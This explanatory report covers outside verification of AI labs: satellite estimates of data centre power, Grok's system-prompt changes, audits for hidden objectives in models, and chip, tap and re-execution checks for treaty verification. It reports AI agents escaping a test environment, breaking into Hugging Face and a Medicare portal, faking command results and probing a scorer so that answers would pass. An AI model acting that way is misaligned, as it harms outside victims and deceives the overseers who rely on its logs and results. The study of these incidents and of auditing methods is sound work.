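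Epoch AI expects that 80% of the time, the true IT power will be between about 71% and 140% of its estimate. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. Analysts once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings can each house tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

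Epoch AI's figure of 15% of the world's AI compute is the share that its database covered in November 2025, not the share held by xAI or any one site. Press accounts disagree about the figure's meaning, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) shows how it was derived. The 13 American sites tracked that month, which belonged to several companies, held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that customers worldwide had received. By December 2026 Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%, so much of the world's AI compute may be in places that it has not yet examined.

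### Musk's gigawatt

On 19 January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt. Tom's Hardware reported that, according to Epoch AI, a satellite image showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling, far too little for the 550,000 chips that xAI advertised. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* now puts the site's IT power at 239 megawatts that month, 490 in April and 946 in June. If the whole facility used 1.4 times its IT power, it passed one gigawatt that spring, a few months after Musk said it had.

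Epoch AI's forecast was also too early. In November 2025, it expected the whole facility to pass one gigawatt in February 2026, twelve months after work began, as xAI had projected. Observers can use images to correct an owner's account of a site's current state, but their forecasts must still rely partly on his plans.

Epoch AI's estimate for September 2026 was still about 946 megawatts, which also depends partly on the company's figures. In its prospectus, SpaceX gave 210 megawatts for the first cluster at Colossus 2, 220 for the second and "over 400" for the next expansion. These add up to 830, and adding 14% gives 946. Epoch AI needed the images to show that the expansion had happened. By June there was enough cooling for about 850 megawatts of IT power and enough generating equipment for about 900. Epoch AI had thus confirmed the owner's figure to within about 10%, which is good evidence,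 but it had not measured 946 megawatts from the images.

The figure is also too uncertain for a close ranking. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated in November, placed Colossus 2 second to an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Anthropic uses and that had 1,037 megawatts. With errors of the usual size, the true order could easily be the reverse.

SpaceX reported 1.7 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of September, according to Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3*. That is about 30% more than Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus 2 and the older Colossus 1, which add up to about 1.3 gigawatts. SpaceX may have counted the power for cooling, included other sites, or exaggerated. Epoch AI's estimates are not precise enough for a gap of this size to show that the company's figure is wrong.

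Even a perfect measurement of the data centres' capacity would not show how much compute Musk's own researchers have. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* records that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all of that site's capacity, and Anthropic also shares Colossus 2 with SpaceXAI and Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX has acquired. Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026) reports that SpaceX now earns most of its AI revenue by renting out data centres. An outsider who assumed that Grok used all of both sites would badly overestimate its compute. The rental income is weak evidence about Musk's aims, because he might be raising money to build the best model or might have stopped trying to build it.

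### Steel in Ajman and turbines in Memphis

Other builders besides Musk also announce progress early. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of two sites with what their owners had announced or had permission to build. At one, in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, the developer Khazna is building a 100-megawatt data centre. Khazna announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before shows disturbed earth inside a marked perimeter, so the announcement was true.

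On 21 April 2025 Khazna announced that the "steel structures" were complete. An image taken on 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and images from late May and June show that work on them was still under way. The visible steel was only nearing completion around August. The study notes that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna had originally promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. The press release that exaggerated progress on the steel also moved the end of the first phase to December 2026, which fits the images much better.

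The other site is Colossus 1, where local people objected to pollution from gas turbines that xAI had installed to generate its own electricity. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, commissioned a flight over the site at the end of March 2025, and the photographs showed 35 turbines. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the authorities had offered xAI permits for 15 temporary turbines. The mayor of Memphis said that only 15 were running and that the company was storing the rest. Ordinary photographs could not test his claim, because a turbine looks much the same whether it is on or off. The Center then released thermal images showing 33 of the turbines giving off heat.

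xAI replied that its temporary units complied with all applicable laws. The county health department had taken the view that turbines which stay for less than a year need no permit. The study calls the extra turbines a clear violation, but this depends on how one reads the rules, which no photograph can decide. The images did show that the mayor was wrong about how many were running.

After the complaints, xAI began to remove turbines, and in July 2025 it received approval for 15 permanent ones. An image from October shows 12. The company put the turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state border in Mississippi, and Epoch AI suggests it may have done so to get approval faster. An analyst who looked only at the Tennessee side would have missed much of the site's power supply.

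### Who changes Grok's instructions

None of these images can show what Musk wants Grok to do. Some of the best evidence comes from Grok's system prompt, the instructions that a chatbot's operator places before every conversation. Changing the prompt is much quicker than retraining the model, and the new instructions take effect at once for every user.

In February 2025 users found that Grok's prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee who had recently come from OpenAI had made the change without asking anyone. The company removed the instruction. On 14 May Grok began replying to unrelated questions on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject on which Musk had often posted. xAI said somebody had made an unauthorised change to the prompt. It promised that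 employees would no longer be able to change the prompt without review, and it began to publish Grok's prompts.

The company would probably have blamed an unauthorised employee whether or not Musk had asked for the changes, so its explanation is weak evidence about who was responsible. The subject of the changes doesn't establish whether Musk asked for them either. An employee might have acted on what he thought Musk wanted, just as Iraqi engineers tightened the specifications of their rockets to look effective to their superiors. But if xAI's account was true, one person could change what Grok told millions of users without anyone else's approval, and this had happened twice in three months.

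In early July, readers of Grok's published prompts noticed a new line telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The published prompts also showed that xAI deleted the line after Grok praised Hitler in posts on X on 8 July. But when the company apologised a few days later, it said the main cause was a change to code "upstream" of the chatbot, which had brought back old instructions, including one to match the tone of the post Grok was answering.

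A published prompt shows which instructions the company is willing to acknowledge. Users can sometimes get a chatbot to reveal its real prompt, so a company that published a false one would run some risk of being caught. But the published text doesn't prove that the company is running that version, that no other code adds to it, or that training hasn't produced the behaviour a secret instruction would. Suppose an owner with a secret instruction would still publish an innocent-looking prompt 90% of the time, and an owner without one always would. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9, so reading the prompt would lower a 10% suspicion only to about 9%.

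Later that July, users discovered that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before giving its opinion on subjects such as Israel and the Palestinians. The programmer Simon Willison looked in the prompt for an instruction to do this and found none. He suspected that the model had connected its own opinions with Musk's because it had learned that xAI made it and that Musk owned xAI. xAI gave much the same explanation and changed the prompt to discourage the searches. This is decent evidence that nobody had ordered them. Users noticed the searches only because Grok displayed them. If training had given the model Musk's opinions directly, there would have been no searches for users to notice.

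### Looking for a hidden loyalty

An AI model has a hidden loyalty if it is secretly disposed to serve a particular person or group. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how the head of a laboratory, or a few employees, might train such a loyalty into a model that companies, government offices and armed forces then adopt. The model would work normally until the person or group it served needed its help. If it also helped to train later models, it might pass the loyalty on to them. Grok's searches for Musk's posts show that a model can favour its owner without being instructed to, though they were not a hidden loyalty, because anyone could see them.

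In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic hid an objective in a chatbot to test whether auditors could find it. They trained the chatbot on invented documents about reward models, which are programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. The documents described odd preferences that reward models supposedly have, such as liking chocolate in recipes. The researchers then trained the chatbot to satisfy these preferences even when users would not want it to, and to avoid admitting what it was doing. Four teams knew that something was wrong with the model and had three days to find out what.

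Three teams could examine the model's weights and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model questions and read the answers, and it failed. This suggests that access matters, but even if it made no difference, there would be a one in four chance that the only failure fell to the team with the least access. The teams also had no model without such an objective to examine, so the experiment could not measure how often auditors would raise a false alarm. Without that rate, nobody can calculate how much a positive finding should count.

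Anthropic later gave the same task to AI agents. An agent working alone found the hidden objective in only 13% of attempts, but pooling the results of many investigations raised this to 42%.

*AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri and colleagues, tests the method on many more cases. The researchers trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, including secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess to it. An AI agent then investigated the models with different sets of tools. It did best when other models helped it write many varied questions. Tools for reading a model's internal workings sometimes helped, but less, which is encouraging for outsiders who can only ask questions. However, the agent had more trouble when models had learned a behaviour from examples rather than from documents describing it, and when the training against confessing was stronger. An owner who wanted to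 hide a loyalty could choose the training method that made it hardest to detect.

He could also make the loyalty appear very rarely. If it affects one question in a million, an auditor who asks 100,000 random questions has about a 10% chance of seeing it. Searching the training data might reveal it sooner, since someone would have had to add examples of it. xAI has released the weights of some older Grok models, but an auditor would need the company's permission to search the current model's training data.

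## OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026: outsiders let in by the laboratory

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic are a useful comparison with directed groups. Neither a government nor a single owner runs them, but outsiders still depend on what each company decides to release. In 2026 both companies invited independent researchers to examine their internal records. Unlike the inspectors in Iraq, who had the authority of the Security Council, these researchers had to negotiate what they could see and publish.

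### The review of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI chose two nonprofits to review the agents' behaviour: METR, which tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how people might lose control of them. Two METR researchers and Redwood's chief scientist did the review.

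Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) set out the terms of their review in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI fixed the period they could study, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with them on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the bad behaviour. In doing so, OpenAI invited an answer that put some of the blame on the test, but the question was fair because the test's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way. The reviewers took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

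The reviewers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. On the first visit they started with about 80 transcripts selected by OpenAI, each a record of what an agent did and the reasoning it wrote down as it worked. OpenAI supplied about 200 more when the reviewers asked for a broader set. The reviewers warned in their first draft that they could not tell how complete the records were. On the second visit they found that the transcripts seemed to cover only a minority of the relevant activity, and OpenAI's own check put the figure at roughly 30%. For the third visit OpenAI used a simple search to collect nearly 1,200 transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. The reviewers also spoke with nine of the company's researchers.

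They could check whether this larger set was complete because the agents had left messages for one another on an improvised message board, and OpenAI had supplied a copy of it. The reviewers picked 100 messages at random, searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one, and found it for 99. If the transcripts had included the agents behind only 95% of the messages, a sample would do this well less than 4% of the time, so the set was probably very nearly complete. But the messages and the transcripts both came from OpenAI, so the test could not reveal an agent that somebody had removed from both. The reviewers saw no sign of this. Hugging Face also had its own logs and published its own account, so OpenAI would have taken a serious risk by giving the reviewers a false picture of the attack.

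The agents had tampered with some of the evidence, faking the recorded result of at least one command in about 7% of the transcripts. The reviewers found only small, obvious fakes, but they might have missed better ones. They had far more text than they could read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models that had carried out the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. They checked samples of its work by hand and caught several errors.

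The agreed questions left out much of what outsiders might want to know. The reviewers did not examine similar behaviour that had begun in May, or the days after 13 July, when agents took over parts of OpenAI's computer systems. They also did not assess the company's safeguards, its internal investigation or how training had produced the behaviour. They could not question the model that had led the attack, because OpenAI had locked it away. According to The Decoder, METR has acknowledged that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

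OpenAI's account of what its staff knew is therefore still a self-report. In its technical report, OpenAI admitted that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that staff traced the activity to agents using a message board and decided the test did not need to stop. The admission is believable because it embarrasses the company, but no independent reviewer has checked whether staff missed other warnings. The security firm CrowdStrike helped to validate the findings, but it was working for OpenAI and its lawyers.

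### Where the reviewers and OpenAI differed

The two accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that they had broken in to get the solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of discovering one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make their answers pass as legitimately found. OpenAI's technical report, published the same day as the reviewers' in August, still described the agents as looking for material that would help them solve their tasks.

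The reviewers' explanation is better supported because it rests on reasoning that the agents wrote down at the time. The choice of explanation matters because a company that thought its agents wanted the answers might only hide the answers better, which would not stop agents that were trying to deceive the scorer.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report also left out the prompt its researchers had given the agents. The reviewers supplied part of it, writing that the researchers had told the agents to use one particular weakness and warned them that any other approach would fail.

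OpenAI could remove any private information from the reviewers' text except a general description of their terms. The reviewers said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from in places they had marked. They also admitted that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of their decisions about the text. They stood by their conclusions, but their tone is probably less reliable than their facts.

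### Late disclosure in Australia

Hugging Face had noticed the attack itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and told Hugging Face that day and the public the next. OpenAI took much longer to report another break-in, which the victim had not noticed.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs that case from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages, which a minister gave to the Australian parliament at a senator's request. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system, and took some non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, after reviewing old agent runs. On 10 September, another 29 days later, it emailed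 Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The email went to an address for tips from the public, and nobody at the agency saw it until the following afternoon. The prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the email.

The 54 days show that OpenAI was slow to notice what its agents were doing, but it then chose to wait another 29 days before telling the government. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that it had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he apologised and said it would have been better to inform the government "even with partial information". His explanation might justify a delay of a few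 days, but the agency mainly needed to know that its portal had a weakness, and OpenAI could have told it that immediately.

OpenAI may disclose incidents faster when the victim already knows, but two cases are too few to establish this. It would have good reason to, since a company gains little by keeping quiet about an attack that someone else has announced. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. The company has now notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents and is reviewing agent runs back to November 2025. An outsider who counted only the incidents that victims had detected would have greatly underestimated the problem.

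### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

Companies also report on their own progress. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research, up from less than 1% in February. Such a figure is useful to outsiders because a laboratory whose models do much of the research might improve those models much faster. But Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make the ratings behind this figure.

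To reproduce the figure, an outsider would need a complete list of the research, the weight given to each piece, and a precise definition of "leading", since people still supervise the work. Suppose a laboratory has 100 projects and its model leads 26 small ones, which together use 5% of the laboratory's compute. The model then leads 26% of the research by number of projects but only 5% by compute.

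With the full list, she could draw a random sample and ask people, or another company's models, to rate the records without seeing Anthropic's ratings. A sample of 400 pieces of work would usually give a share within about 4 percentage points of the true share, if the new raters were accurate.

The new ratings would also show how often Anthropic's models had made mistakes. Suppose a rater wrongly credits Claude with 10% of the work that people led, and misses 10% of the work that Claude led. If Claude's true share were 20%, the rater would report

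0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%

The February figure is a useful check on this, because a rater that made so many mistakes would have reported at least 10% that month. If the same model rated both months with the same instructions, it can rarely have credited Claude with other people's work in February. It might do so more often now, because people and Claude probably share more of the work, and shared work is harder to classify. The rise since February is therefore more believable than the 26% figure.

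The Hugging Face reviewers' trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol is another reason to have someone else check the ratings, since a model may rate another model's work too generously. Anthropic also had a reason to prefer a high figure beyond the usual wish to impress investors. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was arguing that month for slower development, and rapid progress would strengthen his case.

No law requires Anthropic to keep publishing the figure. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues note that companies have no duty to disclose the vast majority of what outsiders would need to know about automated AI research. They want companies to publish such measures voluntarily, but would limit mandatory public disclosure to information about managing risks.

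### Evaluators inside the laboratories

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a laboratory with continuing access. In September 2026 Amodei promised to give such evaluators access to Anthropic similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised to do the same at OpenAI. With that access, the Hugging Face reviewers could have investigated how training produced the agents' behaviour.

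Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. The sources were anonymous, but Reuters also saw an existing contract that let a laboratory stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information.

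Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic is paying for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

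METR later got better terms. Anthropic has given six of its researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications. It can ask METR to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model architecture, and METR may tell readers what kind of information was removed and whether it agrees with the removal. METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. Other evaluators do narrower reviews, and some need Anthropic's permission to publish.

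On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against their developers. They will investigate whether training encouraged such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether anyone would notice it in the models' reasoning.

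OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The restriction on publishing what employees say could make it harder to report on the company's aims, because employees may know about instructions that leave little trace in the data.

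In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. This seems right, since OpenAI chooses what to show based on what each evaluation needs, while an employee can come across things nobody thought to ask about.

According to press reports, the laboratories have also come close to agreeing to test one another's models. A rival would have the skill to find faults and a motive to reveal them, but it might also exaggerate them. A company would also be more reluctant to show an unreleased model to a rival than to anyone else.

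### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI, signed an accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, and evaluators still have no uniform rules, so Musk could keep his promise even if he chose the auditor and limited what the auditor saw.

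Good access would not solve every problem either. Alex Mallen, a Redwood researcher, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results are informative about how a model behaves outside the test's particular settings.

### Why the companies limit access

The companies' main worry is that evaluators will carry trade secrets to competitors. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and forbidding anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Such a ban would protect secrets but make it harder for one evaluator to compare the companies.

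Companies often want to protect the same information that evaluators need. OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained the model behind the Hugging Face attack, saying they were intellectual property. Those details might have helped explain the model's behaviour. But their removal is only weak evidence that they were damaging, just as Pfizer's resistance to Russian inspectors was only weak evidence of a weapons programme.

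Access also takes up staff time, often when staff have little to spare. Early in August the Hugging Face reviewers proposed a much fuller set of records, and OpenAI said reconstructing it would take substantial additional time. The proposal was optional, and the company provided most of the records requested in a later version. The delay still shows the value of an evaluator with continuing access, who could start collecting records before an incident.

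### What the law requires

Platformer points out that OpenAI was not required to publish so much detail about the attack. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does impose some duties on companies that train the largest models. The biggest of them must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and report any "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days. The public doesn't see these reports, but the state can fine a company that breaks the rules.

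The Medicare breach probably did not count as a critical safety incident, because the law's definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, although it includes some cases in which a model deceives its own developer. If the breach had counted, OpenAI would have had to report it to California by 27 August, two weeks before it emailed Services Australia. The Australian government might still have heard nothing.

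Two bills before Congress would go further. The FRONTIER Act, as Fist and colleagues describe it, would give companies 72 hours to report critical safety incidents and require them to send the Department of Commerce confidential assessments of the risks from internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require reports on some models that a company uses only internally. Australia is considering a reporting law, which OpenAI has said it would welcome.

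Illinois's SB 315 adds compulsory audits from 2028. A company can't end these audits because it dislikes a finding, as it could end visits by outsiders it had invited. But an auditor's independence also depends on who chooses and pays the auditor.

The European Union's AI Act gives officials the strongest access. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, test the models itself or through experts it appoints, and ask for source code. It can fine companies that refuse. However, these powers mainly cover models on the European market. OpenAI never intended to release the model that led the Hugging Face attack, so the Commission might have had difficulty demanding access to it.

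### Employees who speak out

Early in October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Both explanations could be true, since an employee could break the rules by telling an evaluator something the company considered secret, and outsiders don't know what the men had shared. Balesni also said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators at OpenAI may learn less from the staff, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

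SB 53 forbids companies to punish employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can deal with it. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally. An engineer in another department who saw evidence of a hidden project might not qualify for the protection against punishment. The law also doesn't list journalists or outside evaluators among the people a protected employee may report to.

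The European Union protects people, including employees and contractors, who report breaches of its AI Act. In the United States, Fist and colleagues still list whistleblower protection for AI workers among the measures Congress should enact.

These laws would do little to expose a government's own project. SB 53 excludes the lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, and a state cannot ordinarily regulate a federal agency. The European Act exempts AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. If the government hired a private laboratory, SB 53 might still apply to the company, but the company could redact its published documents to protect national security. An employee who objected would have to rely mainly on the older federal protections for contractors and on inspectors general, and would have to avoid revealing classified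 information to anyone without clearance.

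## A monitored data centre: checking declared AI work

The evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic depend on companies that invited them. Rival governments that had agreed to limit AI would need checks that work even when the host is trying to cheat. In a hypothetical case, a state laboratory runs a data centre with 10,000 AI chips. Under a treaty, the laboratory has declared all the work its chips do, and a rival government has sent a team to verify the declaration. The laboratory fears that the team will steal its models, and the team fears that the declaration is false.

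### Two questions about the declaration

The visitors must check whether the laboratory has described its declared work truthfully. Suppose it says it spent January training a model on scientific papers, and supplies the papers, the code and the finished weights. The visitors need to know that this code and these papers produced those weights. They must also check whether the declared work accounts for all the chips' time, because the laboratory could describe its January training accurately but leave out a second model it trained on a tenth of the chips.

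Baker and colleagues separate these questions from two others: whether the declared work breaks any rule, and whether the state has undeclared data centres. They point out that a system of checks is only about as good as its weakest part, since a cheat will exploit the question the verifier is worst at answering.

Three of their six layers are technical: security features inside the chips, network taps on the cables, and analogue sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence services. A fully developed layer should be able to answer every question by itself, so the others serve as backup. If three layers each had a 60% chance of catching a cheat, and their failures were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.4<sup>3</sup>, or about 94%. But the layers aren't entirely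 independent. For example, the taps and the sensors both need trusted computers to analyse their data, and a cheat who corrupted those computers might defeat both.

### Security features inside the chips

The most direct method is to make the chips record their own work. It depends on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could write a certificate for every job, listing the code, data and model involved, and sign it with a secret key stored in the chip. Anyone can check such a signature, but only the holder of the key can produce it. To stop the laboratory from discarding inconvenient certificates, each chip could also store a count of the certificates it had issued in memory that nobody can reset. If the counters added up to 5,000 and the laboratory handed over 4,990 certificates, the verifier would know that ten were missing.

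Some chips also have a feature called Confidential Computing, which protects data while an agreed program works on it. The laboratory could load its model and the verifier its test questions, and neither would see what the other had supplied. The program would release only the results. Companies including Nvidia and Huawei have built or announced versions of this feature, and the UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic to run confidential safety tests.

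These features would give the verifier the clearest view of the chips' work, but they are probably not secure enough for use between rival states. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student with a laptop who in 2020 broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification. A government that owned the chips and could take them apart would be a far more capable attacker. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers had found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's products of this kind.

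Manufacturers can sometimes repair the software on a chip they have sold, but usually not its circuits. If the security features of existing chips turned out to be flawed, owners might have to replace the chips. Nvidia shipped roughly 4 million data centre chips in 2023, and replacing that many H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The taps and sensors are separate devices, so engineers could add them to chips that are already running.

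### Network taps

Chips that train a model together constantly exchange partial results, so the traffic between them reveals a lot about their work. Baker and colleagues suggest recording a random sample of this traffic, since there is too much to record in full, and checking whether it fits the declaration. A connection between two servers may carry 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, and connections between individual chips can carry ten times as much. Tapping the connections between chips would mean redesigning hardware that manufacturers often package with the chips. Taps between servers are easier to add but miss whatever happens inside each server. No one yet knows how to confirm from the recorded traffic that the chips ran only the declared program.

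In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, Cankaya proposes putting the taps on the cables that connect groups of chips to the outside world. These cables are easier to tap and carry much less data, including users' questions and the model's answers. A tap there cannot detect a secret job while it runs, but it should record anything the job sends out along the cable.

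The laboratory would have to let its rival's device read all this traffic. To make that acceptable, the device would send the verifier only hashes. A hash is a short string of digits that a public formula computes from a file. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and in practice nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash or find another file with the same hash.

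The laboratory also needs to know that the tap sends nothing else. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, use an optical splitter for this. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused together, so that light entering one comes out of both. The splitter gives the laboratory an exact copy of what the tap sends to the verifier, which the laboratory can check against hashes computed from its own records. Both sides can inspect the fused glass under a microscope, whereas there is no accepted way to prove that a modern processor has no hidden weakness.

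### Power meters and the chips' time

Analogue sensors measure physical quantities such as power, temperature and electromagnetic emissions. Epoch AI has to estimate a site's power from pictures of its fans, but a verifier with access to the building could put a meter on every rack and see when the chips were busy. It would be harder to work out how much calculation they did, because a busy chip may run at anywhere from less than 1% to 90% of its peak speed, depending on the task and the software.

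One solution is to compare the time the chips were running with the time the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours needed = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × fraction of peak achieved)

Suppose the laboratory declares a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and each chip has a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, or 3.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> an hour. If the chips achieved 40% of their peak speed, the run took about 6.9 million chip-hours. In 30 days, 10,000 chips supply 7.2 million chip-hours, so the declared run accounts for 96% of their time.

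The answer depends heavily on the 40% figure. If the laboratory's engineers could reach 50%, the run needed only 5.6 million chip-hours, leaving 1.6 million unexplained. That is almost 60% of the chip-hours DeepSeek reported for the official training of V3. A laboratory could therefore try to hide a substantial project by claiming that its software was slower than it really was.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could assume the laboratory works as efficiently as anyone could. This would make it harder to hide a project but would produce false alarms, because an honest laboratory with mediocre engineers would have a gap that it couldn't explain. The verifier could also compare how the power rises and falls over time with the pattern that the declared work should produce. Even so, they conclude that external devices are best suited to a period when a small undeclared share of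 the computing would not be dangerous. Reducing the error would require more devices, perhaps one for every chip, which would mean manufacturing and installing millions.

### Fingerprints, samples and re-runs

Meters and taps don't prove that the declared work is genuine, so the verifier can have trusted chips repeat some of it, which is called re-execution. The laboratory first has to commit itself to a record. While training a model, it regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights at that moment. It gives the verifier a hash of every checkpoint and of the code and data used between checkpoints. When the finished model answers users, the taps supply hashes of the questions and answers. The laboratory keeps all the originals and writes a list of what they are.

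The verifier later picks some of these records at random. The laboratory doesn't know in advance which ones the verifier will pick, and it cannot alter a record afterwards without changing its hash. It sends the chosen originals to a sealed room of computers inside the data centre. These computers recompute the hashes to confirm that they have the originals. Then they load the checkpoint from the start of a training segment, run the declared code on the declared data, and compare the result with the checkpoint at the end. To check an answer given to a user, they run the declared model on the same question. Only a short verdict leaves the room, so the verifier never sees the weights or the data.

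A modest number of samples can catch a surprisingly small amount of cheating. If a fraction *f* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them, the chance that every sampled record is genuine is (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The chance of catching at least one false record is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If 1% of the records are false, a verifier who checks 300 of them has a probability of 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%, of finding at least one false record. If only 0.1% are false, the probability falls to 26%. The verifier could raise it to 95% by checking about 3,000 records, or could repeat the smaller audit. Twelve monthly audits of 300 records would have a 97% chance of catching, at least once, a laboratory that falsified 0.1% of its records every month.

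The total number of records doesn't appear in the formula, so a bigger data centre doesn't need a bigger sample to catch the same percentage of cheating. But at a bigger site, the same percentage allows a much larger secret project. With 10,000 chips, 1% of a month's chip time is 72,000 chip-hours, less than 3% of what DeepSeek reported for training V3. With a million chips, it is 7.2 million chip-hours, enough to train V3 two and a half times. So the verifier of a very large site would have to look for cheating at much smaller percentages.

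The formula also assumes that the trusted chips detect every false record they re-run. If they detected only half, 300 samples would give about a 78% chance of catching a laboratory that had falsified 1% of its records.

The compute needed for an audit depends on how the laboratory divides up its work. If it splits the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP training run into 10,000 segments, re-running 300 of them would take 3% of the original compute, about 210,000 chip-hours, and would keep 300 trusted chips busy for 29 days. Shorter segments would take less compute to re-run, but the laboratory would have to store more checkpoints.

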